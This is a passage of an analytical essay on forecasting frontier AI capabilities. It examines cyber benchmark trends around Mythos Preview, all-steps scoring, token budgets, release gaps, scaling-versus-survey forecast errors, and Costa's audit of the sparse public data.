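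The apparent size of the jump also depended on the choice of tests. The analysis cited CyberGym as its best evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on the trend line. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so even a much stronger model might not have scored much higher. Much of the lead in the Cyber-ECI came from newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

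Epoch AI's estimate is therefore better evidence about building attacks, where the trend did break. Meserole's description fits general ability and possibly the discovery of flaws. It is less clear that hacking ability is now improving at a permanently faster rate. AISI left the question open, and Anthropic found Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview two months later.

Those newer tests had not been released before April, so nobody forecasting then could have used them.

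### Tests that require every step

Steady progress can also produce a sudden pass, depending on how testers score the attempts. A model completes a cyber range only if it succeeds at every step. If the steps are independent and the model has the same chance p of succeeding at each, its chance of completing all n is pⁿ. The table applies this formula to a range with 32 steps, the number in "The Last Ones", and assumes that an attempt ends at the first failure.

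| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

As the success rate per step rises from 90% to 98%, the completion rate rises from 3% to 52% and the average number of steps completed rises from 9 to 23. The average starts to rise much earlier, so it gives more warning. In this model, an increase of only about two percentage points in success per step, from 96.3% to 98.4%, raises completions of the range from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10.

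Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. One difficult step can stop every attempt at the same place, and a model that passes it may then complete the rest easily. Chaining steps is also a separate skill. *CyScenarioBench*, a set of tests from the AI security company Irregular, describes models that do well on separate tasks but fail when they must put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Multiplying success rates from separate tasks would therefore overstate what such models can do.

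Researchers had already argued about sudden gains of this kind. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear in larger language models but not in smaller ones, and which cannot be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near zero and then rose steeply as models grew.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps often came from the scoring method. An answer with several digits gets no credit unless every digit is right, so its score behaves like the completion rate of a cyber range. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, scores rose smoothly across the same models. Ruan and colleagues later found that several such jumps also followed smooth curves.

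Schaeffer's argument is useful to forecasters, who can track partial progress instead of waiting for the first full success. But the jump in full completions still matters, because an attacker who stops at step 28 has not taken over the network.

Someone who followed partial progress on "The Last Ones" could have expected a full completion soon. *How good is Mythos?* notes that Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, and AISI's paper on its ranges reported step counts for models up to Opus 4.6. For "Cooling Tower", *How good is Mythos?* found too little information on partial progress to estimate a trend, so outsiders had far less reason to expect the first completion.

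### Larger token budgets

A model can fail a task it is able to solve if the test's token budget is too small. AISI and Irregular each gave models much larger budgets than usual on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

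Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling.

The larger budgets were affordable, since an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because each model has to make several attempts at many tasks. Comparing models at equal token budgets can mislead because prices differ. *How good is Mythos?* reported that GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token than Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.5 might do better if the two were compared at equal cost.

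McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined token budgets on a wider range of tests. All ten models they studied on AISI's single-skill hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points to the score. This difference is another reason not to judge progress in hacking from a software benchmark, which is what Meserole did.

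They also confirmed that testing with a fixed budget can increasingly understate what newer models can do. When a tester raises the limit, the hidden gains appear all at once.

However, Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks under the usual token limit, so larger budgets don't explain that result, the most striking of the spring. Budgets matter more for the cyber ranges, where AISI allowed far more tokens.

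AISI and Irregular measured the effect on models released up to November 2025, so testing organizations had this information before Mythos Preview existed. Outsiders could use it only once these organizations published results at several budgets, and many published scores still came from a single budget.

### Tests of similar difficulty

Tiers give early warning only if models pass them at different times. AISI defines its tiers by human experience, but two tasks that require very different amounts of human training may be almost equally hard for a model.

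Models saturate a benchmark faster when its scores rise more steeply with capability. Epoch AI compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points on WeirdML, a machine-learning test, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If models gain 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

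If two tiers have steep curves and difficulties only two points apart, models would reach 50% on them about seven weeks apart. In Epoch AI's data, record-setting models since September 2024 came between seven and eight weeks apart on average, so a single release could easily pass 50% on both.

McFadyen and colleagues found evidence of something similar in AISI's hacking tasks. Newer models solved more tasks than older ones, and the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks, which narrows the gap between the upper tiers over time. This pattern fits the spring results, when Mythos Preview passed several of AISI's hardest tests at once. But models did not master all of AISI's tiers at the same time, since they had already solved the basic tasks while still failing many of the expert ones.

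Forecasters can't predict such a cluster without knowing how hard each test is for models. They can't learn this while every model scores zero, because a test that is slightly too hard gives the same result as one that is far too hard. For the hardest tests, nobody knew this until a model began to succeed on them.

For the middle tiers, AISI had results for each task that could show whether models were close to solving several groups of tasks at once. The public had less information. Epoch AI had to read AISI's tier scores off published graphs to include them in its index.

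### Later versions and gaps between releases

Developers improve models continuously during training but release them only occasionally. A newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed the one AISI had tested first. AISI concluded that its estimate of what AI can do can change noticeably with a later version of the same model. A forecaster who counted only new model names would have missed the improvement between versions.

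Anthropic had the earliest warning. Signs during training suggested the model would be very capable, and for the first time Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's behavior before allowing wide internal use in February. A few outside testers, including METR and Epoch AI, also tried the model before the announcement. Other forecasters had no published scores to work from.

Differences in how models are dated complicate any measure of how far ahead Mythos Preview was. *How good is Mythos?* notes that other models in its trend are dated by general release, while Mythos Preview is dated by its announcement because Anthropic had not made it generally available. A model announced before its release will look further ahead than an equally good one that a company keeps secret until launch.

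Long gaps between releases can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a company's models improve by 14 ECI points a year, and its latest release scores 50% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. A new model released two months later would score 62%, while one released six months later would score 81%. The rate of progress is the same in both cases, but forecasters have fewer results to work from when releases are further apart.

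Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and planned to release it in June, but abandoned it, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which cites Bloomberg. That left about eight months between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Gemini 4 Argon in October. Smaller models gave outsiders a partial view of progress in between. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August, scored 157.1 on the ECI, 2.5 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

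Google DeepMind could follow its progress more closely with an internal index of 92 tests. According to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company's October report showed that the index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data fit both an unchanged pace and a moderate acceleration.

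Argon was above the trend, and a release gap can't explain this because the trend already accounts for elapsed time. Google DeepMind attributed the extra gain to more investment and computing power, rather than to AI speeding up research. An outsider who knew about the larger training effort could have expected a stronger model, but would have needed the company's internal results to estimate how much stronger.

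## The methods compared on the same tests

Two groups forecast scores on the same three tests for around the start of 2026. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated from the scores of earlier models, and respondents to the AI Digest survey gave their own estimates. The table compares their central forecasts with the best score when the survey opened and the best published score at the end of 2025.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Scaling forecast | Survey median | Outcome |
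|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13, on five of seven tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| VCT | | | Match a top team after 2030 | Matched by April 2025 |

The scaling forecasts for Cybench and SWE-bench assume high elicitation, while the one for RE-Bench assumes low elicitation. The VCT entry is a date rather than a score and comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a separate survey of biology experts and superforecasters.

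### Where the two methods agreed and where they parted

Both methods underestimated the Cybench score, by 16 and 20 points, and overestimated the SWE-bench score, by 6 and 7 points. On RE-Bench, the survey median was almost exactly right and the scaling forecast was 0.40 too low.

Averaging forecasts helps most when their errors are in opposite directions and cancel out. On these three tests, the outcome never fell between the two forecasts, so their average would always have been less accurate than the better forecast.

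Cybench scores rose by 47 points over the year, from the 35% in the table. The scaling forecast predicted 66% of that rise and the survey 57%. On SWE-bench, both predicted about a quarter more improvement than occurred. On RE-Bench, the scaling forecast predicted only a quarter of the actual rise and the survey 94%.

The two Cybench predictions were only four points apart, but their errors differ more when measured in time. Using the rate of increase each forecast predicted, the scaling forecast was about six months slow and the survey about 11 months slow, because respondents expected scores to rise more gradually. A defender who planned by the survey would have been ready about five months later than one who used the scaling forecast.

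The one-point difference on SWE-bench is not meaningful, because Pimpale and colleagues give their high-elicitation forecast as 87% in their results but 85% in their list of contributions.

The two groups forecast slightly different things on RE-Bench. Binksmith and colleagues, who ran the survey, allowed a model many attempts at each task as long as the total cost stayed below that of paying a person. The scaling forecast was based on results from testers who had put little effort into elicitation. If its curve had started from 0.60 at the end of 2024 and risen at the same pace, it would have reached about 0.89 a year later, so the low starting point accounts for 0.16 of its 0.40 miss. The survey would still have been closer to the actual score.

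Survey respondents also judged the uncertainty on Cybench better than the scaling team did. Seven in ten respondents gave 80% ranges that included the actual score, while models passed 90% before the start of the scaling forecast's 95% interval for that date. The comparison is loose because respondents gave ranges for a score and the scaling team gave an interval for a date.

### The missing virology forecast

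The closest thing to a trend forecast in biology relies on software tasks. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, estimates when AI will give various kinds of help with biological weapons. It puts meaningful help for novices in late 2025 and help for experts developing novel threats in late 2026, but doesn't project a VCT score.

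The essay based its second date on METR's time horizon because it found that most biological evaluations concerned novices and gave little sense of a trend for experts. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and horizons had recently doubled about every four months. The essay therefore projected that models would reach a 50% horizon of eight hours around April 2026 and an 80% horizon of eight hours around December.

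In February, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on software tasks at 50% success, about two months earlier than forecast. But the essay gave no data linking eight-hour software tasks to biology, only the argument that an AI able to do such tasks could automate much of an expert's work. In November, Anthropic still judged that its newest model had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. The essay could still be right, because its date depends on fairly reliable success and has not yet passed.

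Someone could now make a more direct forecast using SecureBio's dashboard, which has more than three years of biology scores for models from nine companies, all tested in the same way. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines tests by the same method as the ECI. The dashboard did not include a projection when it launched.

### Three tests, but fewer than three independent results

The Cybench and RE-Bench outcomes came from Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Anthropic and Google released within a week of each other in November 2025. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count four leading companies that released major models in the 25 days from November 17. If the forecasts had been for mid-November instead of the end of the year, neither outcome would have counted, and both methods would have looked less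 pessimistic.

The same problem affects the results from 2026. Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's longest hacking tasks, passed Anthropic's two long virology tasks and reached the limit of METR's suite. A forecaster would have missed in all three fields by failing to anticipate this one model, and someone counting the misses could mistake them for three separate failures.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the best scores on every major benchmark it examined rose from 2020 to 2025. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because record scores cannot fall, so any two sets of records will appear to rise together. Ruan and colleagues found stronger evidence in a single component that accounts for most of the differences between individual models.

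Correlated errors reveal less about a method's average accuracy than independent ones do. If n errors have the same correlation ρ with one another, they are worth this many independent errors:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, three of them give only as much information as 1.5 independent errors. The true correlation is unknown, but it can't be perfect, since both methods' forecasts were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench.

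Binksmith and colleagues found that respondents' answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated too, so people who expected high scores on one benchmark tended to expect them on others. A respondent who generally expects fast AI progress will therefore look like a skilled forecaster on every benchmark where scores rise quickly.

### Forecasts made with different information

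Of the 413 survey respondents whom AI Futures Project scored, 138 answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 answered afterwards. The survey's overall forecast is the median of everyone's central estimates, so it mixes forecasts made with and without that news. People who answered later generally expected faster progress.

Pimpale and colleagues published two months after the announcement, but the strongest model in their ratings data was the older o1. Many survey respondents therefore knew more about reasoning models than the scaling forecast reflected. The respondents' median forecast for Cybench was still lower, perhaps partly because the organizers had given them an outdated starting score.

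The table leaves out the last Cybench estimate on Metaculus, because forecasters there could revise their answers as results appeared.

The outcomes don't quite match the questions either. Binksmith and colleagues specified the benchmark's original 40 tasks in the Cybench question. Anthropic's 82% omits one task, which hardly matters, but Google's RE-Bench score omits two, which could affect the comparison.

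Some of the survey's organizers were also close to its participants. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method, and several of his colleagues took part. For that reason, he stayed anonymous on the public leaderboard. The benchmark questions left little room for favoritism because their outcomes were published scores, but the questions about OpenAI's risk levels needed more judgment.

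### Which misses people write up

Because a record score can't fall, a forecast of one can be proved too low before its deadline, but not too high. If someone predicts that the best score in December will be 60% and a model scores 80% in April, the forecast has already failed. A forecast of 95% could still come true until the end of December. All the forecasts of record scores for the end of 2026 that are already known to be wrong were therefore too low.

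Forecasters also have more reason to revisit a prediction when something dramatic happens. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra graded ten of her qualitative predictions five months early. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and a run of AI-proved theorems seemed to have refuted this. On a closer look, she found the result more ambiguous. Although Cotra revisited the whole list, she did so because she appeared to have underestimated AI on that one prediction.

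This bias is less of a concern for the three forecasts in the table that both methods made. The survey's organizers promised from the start to grade every question at the end of the year, and the scaling team published its numbers in advance. AI Futures Project also released a spreadsheet grading all the quantitative predictions in *AI 2027*, including its overestimate on SWE-bench. The bias is a greater concern for the forecasts about 2026, many of which drew attention because Mythos Preview had surpassed them.

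Using published scores creates a bias in the other direction. A company may have a better model it has not tested or a better result it has not released, so the true best score can be higher than the recorded one, but not lower if the recorded score is sound. An underestimate such as the one on Cybench is therefore certain, and could be larger than it looks. An apparent overestimate could be due to missing data, though this is unlikely for SWE-bench, where companies were eager to advertise high scores.

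### Costa's audit of the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones by relating the computing power used to train a model to its capabilities. He concluded that the public data could not support this forecast. His record covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, and ends on August 12, 2026.

Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates existed for all 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. METR horizons existed for 26 systems, all closed. None of the closed systems from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate, so a forecast based on compute would have to leave out the models behind that year's largest surprises. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates instead of compute partly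 because they faced the same shortage of estimates.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon program. He converted this concentration into an equivalent number of equally large sources by squaring each source's share, adding the squares to get 0.542, and dividing 1 by that total. The result, 1.85, means the record is about as diverse as if two organizations had each supplied half of it. A systematic error in METR's human task times would affect most of the record.

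The 73% figure probably overstates METR's dominance. Costa selected systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's horizons, and he warns that the sample is not a census. METR's 52 results also amount to two for each of the 26 systems, presumably one horizon at 50% success and one at 80%. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%.

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 causes a more direct problem for scoring forecasts. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons of seven systems that METR had measured on both versions, and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). One doubling on the old scale therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months without any change in the models.

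The change of scale affects Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, which she made on the old scale. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes on that scale and 320 on the new one. Starting from those figures, Costa's slope converts 24 hours on the old scale to about 37 on the new one, and his interval runs from 27 to 50. Opus 4.6 would then have been about three months ahead of her forecast path instead of four to five. The conversion extrapolates far beyond most of the models used to fit the slope, but it suggests that the new scale could account for part of the forecast's error.

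Seven systems are too few to estimate the stretch well. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. His method also treats the old measurements as exact, but random errors in them would normally make the fitted slope too shallow, so the true stretch could be larger than 1.206.

The choice of scale matters for ordinary benchmarks too. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a test of exam questions, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 in log-odds, where 1 would mean no stretch, but 1.312 in plain percentages. Scale also affects how the Cybench forecasts compare, since their errors look similar in points but quite different in months.

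Costa thinks useful forecasts are still possible if forecasters state what their numbers depend on. He lists six things that every dated forecast should report:

- the exact target and the group of systems it covers
- the version of the benchmark, and how its scores relate to those on other versions
- the model, software, tools, grader and computing budget
- the data linking the predictor to the outcome, and how the forecast handles missing data
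- the sources of the data, and how far they depend on one another
- a fixed plan for testing the forecast, with a proper scoring rule or a check of interval coverage

The forecasts in the table meet parts of this standard. The survey had detailed rules for what would count as an outcome. The scaling team published its data and tested its method on past scores, but its high-elicitation data combined results from very different software. The team also didn't specify which result should count if a developer later changed the tasks or corrected the grading, as Anthropic did with Cybench.

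### How to keep a better record

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasting methods for RAND, a research organization. Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers checked it. They recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard question formats and a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. They would track machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately, then give more weight to whichever group had been most accurate. They note that no one has yet solved how to apply those weights to forecasts for the distant future.

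Their main precedent is a US intelligence tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and identified people who consistently forecast better than others. They also describe an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low, a difference that a single tournament could not have shown.

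The scaling forecast and the survey have only three tests in common, which are not independent and are too few to compare how reliable the two methods' ranges are. If one method's 80% ranges contained the outcome 80% of the time and another's only 60% of the time, telling them apart with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 80 independent outcomes for each method.

Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates for human-level AI as a stronger signal because surveys, markets and models based on computing power all show it. They also warn that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. Two quite different methods erred in the same direction on every shared test, which supports the warning. Agreement between methods should therefore count for less than it would if their errors were independent.

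The upper end of the 6-to-24-month range may also be too long for questions about scores. The review notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and Cybench saturated after about 18 months. A two-year forecast of its score, made at launch, would have been graded after the best models reached 100%. By then, a forecast that was a year too slow could have missed by only a few points. Asking when models will first reach 50% or 80% would reveal such an error.
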